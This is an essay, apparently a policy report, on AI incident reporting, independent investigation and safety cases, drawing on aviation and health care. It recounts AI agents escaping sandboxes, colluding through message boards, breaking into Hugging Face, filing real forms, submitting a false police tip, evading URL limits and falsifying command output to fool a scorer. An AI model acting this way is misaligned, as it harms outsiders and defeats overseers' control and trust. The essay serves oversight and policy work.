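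The US administration's draft framework for advanced models had no process for reporting incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026). A month later, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that developers had to report and remedy security incidents, calling this a national security duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, citing Anadolu Agency, notes that nobody specified how the government would check compliance or what would happen to companies that did not comply.

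Other proposals are closer to NASA's system. SAFE, an industry proposal from August 2026, took it as a model. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests a compulsory federal repository, along with a channel that removes names so that engineers can describe failures in detail without fearing for their jobs. A draft House defence bill from May would have the Pentagon collect reports about its own AI systems and protect some disclosures, according to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026).

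### The federal guidance on control incidents

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. The guidance defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set. A near miss stops short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

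Unlike California's definition, this one doesn't require an injury. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that an event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. An agent that got out of its test environment and then did nothing would qualify. This threshold is right if the aim is to learn, because the next agent that gets out might cause harm.

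The definition excludes cases in which an attacker directed the agent. If an agent emails out a password because of hidden instructions on a web page, the guidance treats the action as instructed. This separates two problems with different remedies, but the distinction may not matter to the person who lost the password.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit gaps in their controls. Developers should keep logs that agents can't alter, and automatically shut down an agent that misbehaves. After an incident, they should preserve the model's weights, the test environment and records of the actions that the controls blocked. People should verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps with the investigation should come from a different family than the model being investigated.

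The guidance suggests replaying the agent's recorded actions against the strengthened controls to see whether the controls would now stop it. Medicine has no equivalent, because a hospital can't rerun an operation to check whether a new procedure would have prevented the mistake.

If an incident happens during training, the developer should also make sure that the fix neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. Pilots and surgeons don't pose this problem in the same way. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it leaving its test environment, the model may learn to stay inside, or it may learn to avoid the monitor. In the second case, reports would fall while the danger grew.

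TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, criticises the guidance for neglecting the organisations that agents break into. The criticism is partly right. The practices ask developers to notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with them, but they offer those parties no advice. The executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and over 80 by his own tally. About half reached an outsider. His company sells security products, and a tally like this depends heavily on what counts as a single incident.

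### Twenty visa applications and a false tip

A week before the guidance came out, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several cases that show how reporting works in practice.

In one incident, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model then found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete applications in this way, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

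In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it submitted a tip on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description", although the page described no suspect. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached a detective.

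Other models got around restrictions to finish a task. Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to complete some calculations. Mythos 5 used access tokens to reach public records that normally cost money. Several models used link-shortening services to evade Anthropic's limit on the length of web addresses, which was partly meant to block attacks.

Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier, which seems fair. They are still useful for studying delay, because a developer can be slow to notice an incident, to tell anyone about it, or to fix its cause.

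CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, stopped the automated tests then, and told the police on 7 October. TechRadar reports that 84 days passed between OpenAI's breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal and the notice to the government. Fischer and Presta say that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, so it must have gone undiscovered for a little under two months.

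| Incident | Before detection | From detection to notifying the victim | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |
| Breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal | About 54 days | About 30 days | 84 days |

The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Most of it passed before Anthropic knew anything had happened. The nine days Anthropic then took would have been well within California's limit if the law had covered the event. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened the total from 81 days to 75. In the Australian case, it would have saved about 27 days. OpenAI has apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner.

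Repair was the fastest stage in the Philadelphia case. Anthropic stopped the tests on the day it found the tip, and by 9 October it had cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Detection was slow for the visa forms, which Anthropic also found in late September. If it had noticed the single application in May and fixed the cause, it could have prevented the other 19.

Detecting incidents should be easier for AI developers than for hospitals or airlines. NASA depends on pilots to volunteer their mistakes because often nobody else knows about them. An AI agent leaves a transcript, so the developer can search for incidents without relying on whoever caused them to report them. The difficulty is picking out the incidents from the many harmless transcripts. Suppose a developer has 10 million transcripts, 100 of which contain a control incident, and an automated monitor catches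 90% of the incidents but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts. It will flag 90 real incidents and about 100,000 harmless transcripts, or more than 1,100 false alarms for each real incident. The developer would then face the same problem of unread reports as England, but could use a second, more careful monitor to check the flagged transcripts, which costs far less than employing 400 analysts.

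### Candour, liability and safe harbour

A good incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. A nonprofit group has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The federal guidance doesn't say whether an investigation's findings could be used in court, so National Law Review advises companies to conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. A lawyer who wants to limit a client's legal exposure will tend to produce a shorter, later report.

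The worse problem is that the company that searches hardest for incidents has the most to report, and reporting them can draw criticism. Anthropic searched its transcripts, found the tip and told the police, who criticised it publicly. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to report and would have avoided criticism, because the tip had no name on it and the police had taken it for spam.

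A safe harbour is the usual reply. It gives legal protection to those who report a failure promptly and candidly. But the word "protection" can mean several things:

- Nobody may use the report as evidence, though they may prove the same facts in other ways.
- The regulator waives the penalty for the event that the report describes.
- Victims lose their right to sue.

Aviation's system provides the first two protections, but only against the FAA. The 2005 patient safety law provides the first against nearly everyone. Neither removes victims' right to compensation, and an AI safe harbour shouldn't either. A company that has to pay for the damage still has a reason to prevent it, and the victims never agreed to pay for what the industry learns.

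NASA's bargain also doesn't fit AI companies very well. A pilot who reports her own mistake is one of hundreds of thousands of licensed pilots. When an AI agent makes a mistake, a company reports it, and removing the company's name would hide very little because only five or so developers could have written the report and each model has recognisable features. (Anthropic did withhold the names of affected organisations in October, but this was partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organisations' systems.) A confidential channel could still work for individual employees, since there are enough of them to make a reporter hard to identify, or for reports shared with other developers but not the public.

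The FAA's five-year rule would need changing too. A pilot rarely needs the waiver twice in five years, but a company that runs millions of agent tasks might need it twice in a week. A better rule would protect a company's first report of each type of failure and withdraw the protection if the same failure recurs after the company said it had fixed it. Companies that didn't look for incidents shouldn't get protection for the ones outsiders found.

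Offering to waive a penalty encourages reporting only if the penalty was likely. Pilots file reports because the FAA does suspend licences. Fischer and Presta argue that AI companies are mostly not legally responsible when an agent hacks someone on its own, since the main US computer-crime law requires intent. Negligence suits remain possible, but regulators currently have few penalties to waive. A safe harbour would probably draw more reports if lawmakers first created an enforceable duty to report, with a serious fine for concealment.

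American officials have sent mixed signals. In an October television interview, Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, said he wanted candid dialogue with companies, but he also said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if responsibility means repairing the damage and candour protects the company from further punishment, but nobody has put those terms in writing. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent, claims that the force urged agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report. The claim is unconfirmed, and even if it is true, an appeal to agencies would not bind states or private plaintiffs.

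### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI wrote its brief a month before the federal guidance appeared. Even where the two overlap, the brief addresses lawmakers, who could make its recommendations binding, whereas the guidance only advises companies.

| GovAI's recommendation | What the October guidance does |
| --- | --- |
| Make developers report near misses | Invites them to share near misses voluntarily |
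| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Covers mainly training and evaluation |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | Encourages the use of outside auditors |
| Make it easier to tell which agent did something | Asks for logs that can reconstruct each agent's actions |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Lists the data, to be kept as far as an investigation needs it |
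| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Offers no legal protection |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Asks for after-action reports and tested repairs, which nobody checks |

The recommendation on near misses is the hardest to get right. If every blocked action counts as a near miss, developers will overwhelm the regulator with reports, as English hospitals did, but companies can leave out embarrassing cases if they choose what counts. A workable rule might require an immediate report when an agent gets past its last effective safeguard, and a quarterly summary of everything the safeguards stopped.

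Internal use matters because the public may never have used a company's most capable and least restricted models. One of the cases of paid public data in Anthropic's report arose while a company researcher was using Mythos 5 for work, so a law limited to released products or formal tests could miss a similar case.

Incidents can be hard to attribute in practice. The Philadelphia police had an anonymous message and no way to trace it to a model. If agents had to label themselves as AI agents when they contact outside websites, victims could discover incidents without waiting for the developer to report them. An agent that breaks its other rules might also drop its label, so developers would have to add the label outside the agent's control, where its traffic leaves the company's network.

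Judging by medicine's experience, the last recommendation is the most important. Hospitals had enough reports, but nobody with the time to investigate them and the authority to order changes elsewhere. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a planned community where organisations would share lessons, and NIST also intends to update its general guidance on incidents. These are useful first steps, but a community can't follow up with a member that ignores a lesson.

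### Would it work as it does in aviation?

The disclosures of 2026 have led to some changes despite their drawbacks. Anthropic cut off internet access in its internal tests, even though this makes them less realistic. But Anthropic was responding to its own discoveries, as United did in 1974 when it warned its own pilots. The reporting system that followed was meant to get such warnings to other airlines, such as TWA. The harder test for AI is therefore whether OpenAI and Google change their practices because of a report from Anthropic.

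AI incident reporting has only part of what originally made NASA's reporting system for pilots succeed. NIST staff have the technical knowledge to read the reports, but NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which shut down two of Anthropic's models in June without a published standard. The FAA can ground a pilot, but NASA, a separate agency, runs its reporting system. A developer that confides in NIST is telling part of the same department that can take its product off the market. The guidance's other named recipient, the NSA, is an intelligence service. Developers may trust the staff at these agencies personally, but they have less basis than pilots for predicting how the government will react.

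Outsiders can't reliably detect a failure to report. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Some victims will find a break-in on their own systems, but others will see only a piece of spam. A regulator that could inspect a sample of transcripts would be much more likely to detect unreported incidents, although it would also see a lot of confidential material.

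How long incidents go unnoticed, how many are first found by outsiders, and how often the same failure recurs after a repair are better measures of whether the system is failing than the number of reports. A count of reports can't show this, for the same reason that NASA's total doesn't measure the safety of flying. A developer can also estimate how many incidents it is missing. It could plant 50 simulated incidents among its transcripts without telling the team that looks for them. If the team finds 45 of these and 27 real incidents, it probably missed about three real ones, provided that the planted incidents are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

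## Independent investigation of serious failures

An incident report usually comes from the organisation that had the incident, which may have reasons to leave things out. In aviation, an accident board investigates the worst failures. The board is a permanent body of professional investigators that neither flies aircraft nor regulates them. England has a similar body for its health service. In August 2026, outsiders investigated a serious failure at OpenAI, but they had none of an accident board's powers.

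### How an accident board works

Accident investigation boards around the world follow the same short document, Annex 13, from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that built and registered the aircraft can send their own people. In Patient Safety Learning's *Why healthcare needs to operate as a safety management system*, Keith Conradi, a pilot who became head of Britain's air accident investigators, calls Annex 13 the "bible" of the work. He says that if a British aircraft had an incident in Buenos Aires, a British team could join the Argentine one almost seamlessly.

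US law lets the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) secure wreckage, read the flight recorders and subpoena the documents and witnesses it needs. The board also brings in engineers from the manufacturer and the airline, who know the aircraft best, but its own staff direct those engineers and write the analysis without them.

A board also needs independence from the regulator. The NTSB began inside the Department of Transportation, which also houses the FAA. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1975, so its chairwoman could publicly blame the FAA's bureaucracy for the 2025 collision near Washington.

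Accident investigation boards don't decide who is at fault. British law forbids it, and in the United States nobody may use the NTSB's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. So a mechanic can explain a mistake without helping to build a case against his employer. Conradi accepts that people still get blamed after accidents, but in separate proceedings.

Lastly, the board publishes recommendations and tracks them. The transportation secretary must answer the ones addressed to the department within 90 days, and the NTSB publicly grades the answers. It can't do much more than that. For decades it recommended equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, but the FAA never made it compulsory. The airliner in the 2025 collision, which killed 67 people, didn't have it. The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports that on 17 November 2026 two senators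 announced an agreement to require the equipment, but Congress still had to pass the bill. The public record of ignored advice gave the victims' families a strong argument, but it hadn't been enough by itself to get the equipment required.

### England's health investigator

In 2014 Carl Macrae and the psychologist Charles Vincent proposed an independent safety investigator for health care. Their paper prompted a parliamentary inquiry, and Conradi gave evidence. He was surprised by how little professional investigation he found. Hospitals mostly investigated themselves, using staff who had other jobs, weren't necessarily trained to investigate and often worked in the management chain they were examining.

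The government agreed to create the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), and Conradi became its first chief in September 2016. He had about six months to recruit and train people and settle on a method before the first investigation began in April 2017. He would have preferred the legislation first. HSIB couldn't compel anyone to give it information, and its parent body was NHS England, which ran the health service and received most of its recommendations. Conradi doesn't think this affected the findings, but he says some staff wondered whether what they told HSIB would get back to NHS England.

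HSIB usually got the information it wanted, but had more trouble after it finished a report. Some organisations had never received a safety recommendation and didn't know what to do with one. The royal colleges, which set standards for medical specialties, tended to respond quickly. At larger organisations such as NHS England, experts often agreed early on what to change, but final approval then took "an extraordinarily long time". Many organisations accepted the recommendations and acted on them, but there was no system for checking whether the changes had happened or made any difference.

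Airlines are ready to act on an investigator's recommendations because each must have a *safety management system*, a routine for setting safety objectives, assessing hazards and checking that the remedies work. Conradi found nothing like it at any level of English health care. HSIB was therefore partly a superficial transfer of aviation practice. Its investigations were professional, but the health service lacked a similar system for turning their findings into safer work.

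The Health and Care Act 2022 eventually replaced HSIB with the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which opened in October 2023 as a legally independent organisation. It can demand evidence and require a reply to its recommendations. As in transport accident investigations, what witnesses say stays confidential unless the High Court orders otherwise. HSSIB's investigators must, however, pass on evidence of crimes.

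Less than two years later, a government review led by Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB's functions into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The Health Bill of May 2026 would have made this change, according to The King's Fund's *Explaining the Health Bill (NHS Modernisation Bill 2026)* (2026). James, Llewelyn and colleagues report in *Streeting calls on Government to 'face down' powerful interests over NHS data* that the health secretary, James Murray, told MPs the bill would simplify the many bodies concerned with patient safety.

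Murray had a point, since a hospital can't act on unlimited advice from a dozen bodies. But a nurse who confided in the merged investigator would have been talking to her hospital's regulator. Jeremy Hunt, the minister who had set up HSIB, said the change wouldn't save money and that the CQC didn't really want the job. Another Conservative, Bernard Jenkin, said HSSIB was still "very small" and hadn't had the time or money to make a big impact. Both remarks appeared in Bangla Mirror's *Risk of patient safety 'bonfire' with Health Bill changes, Lib Dems say* (2026).

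Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reported that the government backed down in October. A fact sheet from the Department of Health and Social Care, *Health Bill* (2026), now refers to "preserving HSSIB's current status in legislation". The bill had reached the House of Lords by mid-November, according to Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026), so HSSIB has survived for now.

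It is hard to tell whether HSSIB and its predecessor have made patients safer. A small organisation can investigate only a few subjects in a service that was receiving two million incident reports a year. Avoidable hospital deaths also tend to happen one at a time, but Conradi pointed out that everybody would call 11,000 deaths in one hospital in one day a catastrophe.

The United States has no equivalent. A coalition of health-care organisations and patient-safety advocates has campaigned for a National Patient Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. Nanette Barragán, a congresswoman from California, introduced bills in 2022 and 2024 to create one, but neither passed. Because nobody runs all of the country's hospitals, American campaigners needed Congress to act before they could start, whereas English ministers could set up an investigator inside a health service they already controlled and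 give it legal powers six years later.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox that should have cut it off from the internet and from other agents. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat, found they could leave each other messages on a shared internal system, and got onto the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which they took passwords, other credentials and a limited amount of private data.

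The agents were trying to pass the test and had found a way to produce the right answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, on the assumption that it would also check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. Agents had been leaving messages for each other during training since May. One internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about it. They fixed that problem, wiped the messages without realising what they were, and let the tests resume. The agents had a new message board by 8 July. After the attack on Hugging Face, they broke into part of OpenAI's research systems, and an alert exposed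 them on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that in a separate test that day, another internal model used access that the earlier agents had left behind.

OpenAI (2026) promised in July to investigate with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee. It also asked two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Both reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the outside report was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

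*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the outsiders' six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, including the agents' private reasoning, and had spoken to nine OpenAI researchers. To check that the collection was complete, they looked for the agent that wrote each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board.

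OpenAI was generous with this material, but it had set the dates and agreed the questions in advance:

| Subject | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agents did and why, 7–13 July | Examined | Examined |
| Earlier message boards, from May | Examined | Out of scope |
| The break-in to OpenAI's own systems, 13–19 July | Examined | Out of scope |
| How training encouraged the behaviour | Examined | Out of scope |
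| Whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were good enough | Partly examined, review continuing | Out of scope |

The outside investigators therefore studied only the agents, and OpenAI investigated itself. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones that METR had proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test had contributed to the bad behaviour. This was a fair question, because the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. But it concerned a test that others had made, not the training, which was OpenAI's own work.

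OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the outside report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning (a private version had over 100) and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues say they marked any redaction important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it wasn't part of their job.

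In a footnote, they admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An NTSB investigator doesn't have this worry, because Boeing can't decline the next investigation.

Some readers thought OpenAI had got too much credit. On LessWrong's page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter objected to the "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The criticism is fair up to a point, but OpenAI's own report did disclose the missed warning in May and say that the company's training had rewarded a kind of cheating that may have led to the attack. Still, nobody outside OpenAI can tell what else a fuller inquiry would have found.

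### Macrae's case for crash investigators in AI

Macrae (2021) argues in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* that AI needs investigators like aviation's "tin kickers", slang for crash investigators. They assume that the whole system, from the technology to the regulator, produced the failure, and they try to understand why the behaviour made sense at the time. They work openly with everyone involved but keep control of the findings, and they leave punishment to others. Macrae contrasts them with the policemen in the film *Blade Runner*, who secretly hunt down and destroy individual androids that have broken the rules.

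The Hugging Face breach illustrates why investigators should do more than blame the rogue model. OpenAI locked the model away, but its account also cites impossible tasks, rewards for cheating during training, and a warning that didn't reach the right people. Another model could easily fail in the same circumstances. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, accounted for about 5% of the agents involved.

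Macrae also saw that AI companies might ignore what investigators told them. The NTSB has investigated crashes of partly automated cars, and Tesla didn't acknowledge the recommendations it received after a fatal crash in 2016. Uber responded to a fatal crash of its own by promising a safety management system within five years. If a board relies on embarrassing companies into making changes, it will have less influence over those that aren't embarrassed.

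### Can investigators find a cause inside a model?

An expert can examine a broken fan blade and tell whether it cracked slowly or snapped. Nobody can do the same with a trained model, because its tendency to cheat is spread over billions of numbers. The model's written reasoning helps, but it may not reflect what drove the behaviour. If investigators can't find the cause of a failure, they can't recommend a remedy, and Macrae's proposal loses much of its appeal.

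Crash investigators also sometimes lack physical evidence of what failed. In 1994 a Boeing 737 rolled over and dived into the ground near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. The NTSB suspected that a valve had jammed and moved the rudder the wrong way, but the recovered valve showed no sign of it. Investigators combined the flight data with simulations, laboratory tests and the account of a crew who had survived a similar event. After more than four years, they concluded that a jam was the most likely cause, and the FAA later ordered a redesign of the rudder controls.

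People investigating AI failures can do some of this more easily. OpenAI searched old training records for the kinds of behaviour seen in July, and found that unauthorised messages and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. This is a correlation, but a developer can test whether the training caused the behaviour. If it has saved copies of the model from different stages of training, it can give each copy the same impossible task and see when the cheating begins. It can then retrain an early copy without rewarding the cheating, which would be expensive but would come much closer to proving the cause.

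Investigators can also rerun the task with one thing changed. Suppose agents given an impossible task try to leave their sandbox in 30 of 100 runs, but in only 3 of 100 when they are allowed to report that the task is impossible and stop. The difference is far too large to be chance, and it suggests a remedy even if nobody understands the model's internal workings. Crash investigators have simulators, but they can't repeat the real flight with the same aircraft and crew.

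Reruns are less useful when an incident involves many agents. The message board that mattered began with a single agent, and hundreds of others built on what it started. A rerun might go differently by chance, so investigators would have to repeat the whole episode many times with all its agents. If ten reruns produced no attack, the chance of an attack in each run could still be as high as 26% (by the calculation used earlier for clean tests). Reruns would also have to happen in a much safer sandbox, where the agents might notice the difference and behave better.

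The outside team also couldn't rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it made evidence unavailable to investigators. A board with legal powers could order a company to preserve such a model and let investigators run it under guard.

The records themselves may be unreliable. Agents had deliberately falsified the output of some commands in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find. An aircraft can't alter its own flight recorder, and the tamper-proof logs that the October guidance recommends would give AI investigators similar assurance. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter account with the same title, adds that the agents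 rarely seemed to want to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

The amount of reading was another difficulty. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average was two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours per transcript and about 65 working years for all of them. The investigators had to delegate most of the work to AI agents, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. Using a model from a different family, as the guidance advises, would help with this kind of bias but not with ordinary mistakes.

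AI investigators can therefore learn a good deal about causes, sometimes more than crash investigators can. But the best methods require the company's models, computers and training records, so AI investigators depend on access even more than crash investigators do.

### From invitation to legal power

The Hugging Face inquiry has a mixed record on the four questions. It hasn't visibly changed a costly decision. OpenAI delayed its training at real expense, but it announced the delay before the outside report appeared, and the investigators' terms of reference didn't cover its plans for preventing another breach. The investigators may have had some influence in private, since OpenAI's own report drew on their work.

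The conditions that make an accident board effective were mostly missing:

| | NTSB | HSSIB since 2023 | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can compel evidence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sets the scope of the inquiry | Yes | Yes | No, OpenAI had to agree |
| Controls its own report | Yes | Yes | Subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Can require a reply to recommendations | Yes, from the transportation secretary | Yes | No |

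The inquiry is still useful because it produced a detailed public account of how the agents cooperated, which other developers can use even if OpenAI learned nothing from it. But it would become a superficial transfer of aviation practice if companies or governments treated it as the equivalent of an accident board.

Outsiders can easily see whether a company has published an independent inquiry, but no American authority can penalise it for not holding one. GovAI's proposal to make such inquiries compulsory after serious incidents would change that. Foreign victims have even less recourse. Under aviation's rules, Australia leads the inquiry when an airliner crashes there, but when OpenAI's agents entered its Medicare statistics portal, Australia had to wait for OpenAI to tell it about the incident.

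Outcome data can at least show whether the same kind of failure happens again. At OpenAI it did within a month, when the September escape made the company stop training again. Nobody has shown that a better inquiry in August would have found the configuration error behind that escape. But an accident board would have asked whether the repairs covered that kind of error, which the August investigators couldn't do.

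Two bills in Congress would supply some of the missing powers. In September Senator Ed Markey proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, with five members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the board could subpoena evidence and examine failures of government oversight, would have to publish its findings and recommendations, and would have no regulatory role.

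The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on 18 November, would put a similar board inside the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. The board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and could not assign liability or enforce its recommendations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Placing the board inside CISA is a weakness because CISA helped write the October guidance on AI agents, and the board might have to find fault with that guidance. HSIB was in a similar position inside NHS England.

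The United States has already tried a weaker version. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, partly inspired by the NTSB. The board had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked for technology companies. It still published a blunt report in 2024 blaming avoidable failures at Microsoft for a Chinese break-in to government email. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all of the board's members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American telephone companies. The administration could do this immediately because the board existed by executive order. HSSIB exists by statute, so the British government needed Parliament's consent to abolish it, and opponents of abolition had five months to change the government's mind.

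## Safety cases and release thresholds

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough to use. Unlike an investigation, which starts after a failure, it is made before the system is used, and a reviewer then decides whether the argument holds. British heavy industry developed the practice, and frontier developers have recently adopted it. These developers' safety frameworks predate their use of safety cases and rely mostly on release thresholds, which are simpler because they set a limit without requiring a full argument.

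### A safety case for one use of a model

Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what drugs to continue. The hospital sends 20,000 of these letters a year, and its main worry is a wrong dose. A short safety case might look like this:

- The claim is that a wrong dose introduced by the model will leave the hospital no more than once every five years on average, as long as staff use the model only for adults.
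- The evidence comes from two tests. The model drafted 3,000 letters from old records, and pharmacists found no wrong doses. A separate program compares every dose in a draft with the electronic prescription, and it caught 990 of 1,000 errors that staff had planted.
- The argument connects the evidence to the claim. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean drafts mean that at most about 1 draft in 1,000 contains a wrong dose, or 20 a year. If the program stops 99% of those, 0.2 a year get through, or one every five years.

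A safety case is useful mainly because it lets people find the assumptions behind its claim. A good reviewer would challenge the multiplication here, because it assumes that the program catches the model's real errors as often as the planted ones. If the model tends to write doses out in words, which the program can't read, far more than 1% will get through. The hospital could then ban doses in words and run the tests again. The reviewer might also point out that when a doctor prescribes the wrong dose, the model copies it and the program approves it, so the claim can cover only errors that the model adds.

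The developer of a general-purpose model couldn't write this safety case, because it doesn't know about the hospital's prescriptions or its checking program. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) leaves out companies that build products on frontier models and proposes that the developer explain more broadly why its system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four arguments a developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, strong controls would prevent it from causing one, it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Inability is the easiest to test, but that argument stops being true as models improve.

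### Reactors, oil platforms and the Nimrod

A fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957 led Britain to license nuclear plants and require safety cases from their operators. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, offshore operators had to write them too, and the railways and the armed forces followed in the 1990s. In a safety case, the operator argues that it has met a goal set by the regulator. The operator usually knows its plant better than the regulator does, and a goal doesn't go out of date when the technology changes.

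The usual goal is to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than Learned Hand's formula for negligence, which would not require a £2 million safeguard that prevents £1 million of expected harm. The British principle may require it. Some risks are unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce them. Britain's safety regulator generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

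In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod about two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and didn't make this clear to its customer. An independent adviser supported the work without checking it properly.

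Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. The people who wrote the safety case thought they were documenting a fact, so they had little reason to look for hazards. Systems-safety engineer Nancy Leveson considers this a general weakness of safety cases, since people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) adds that defence staff sometimes put their effort into maintaining the argument instead of the safety of the equipment.

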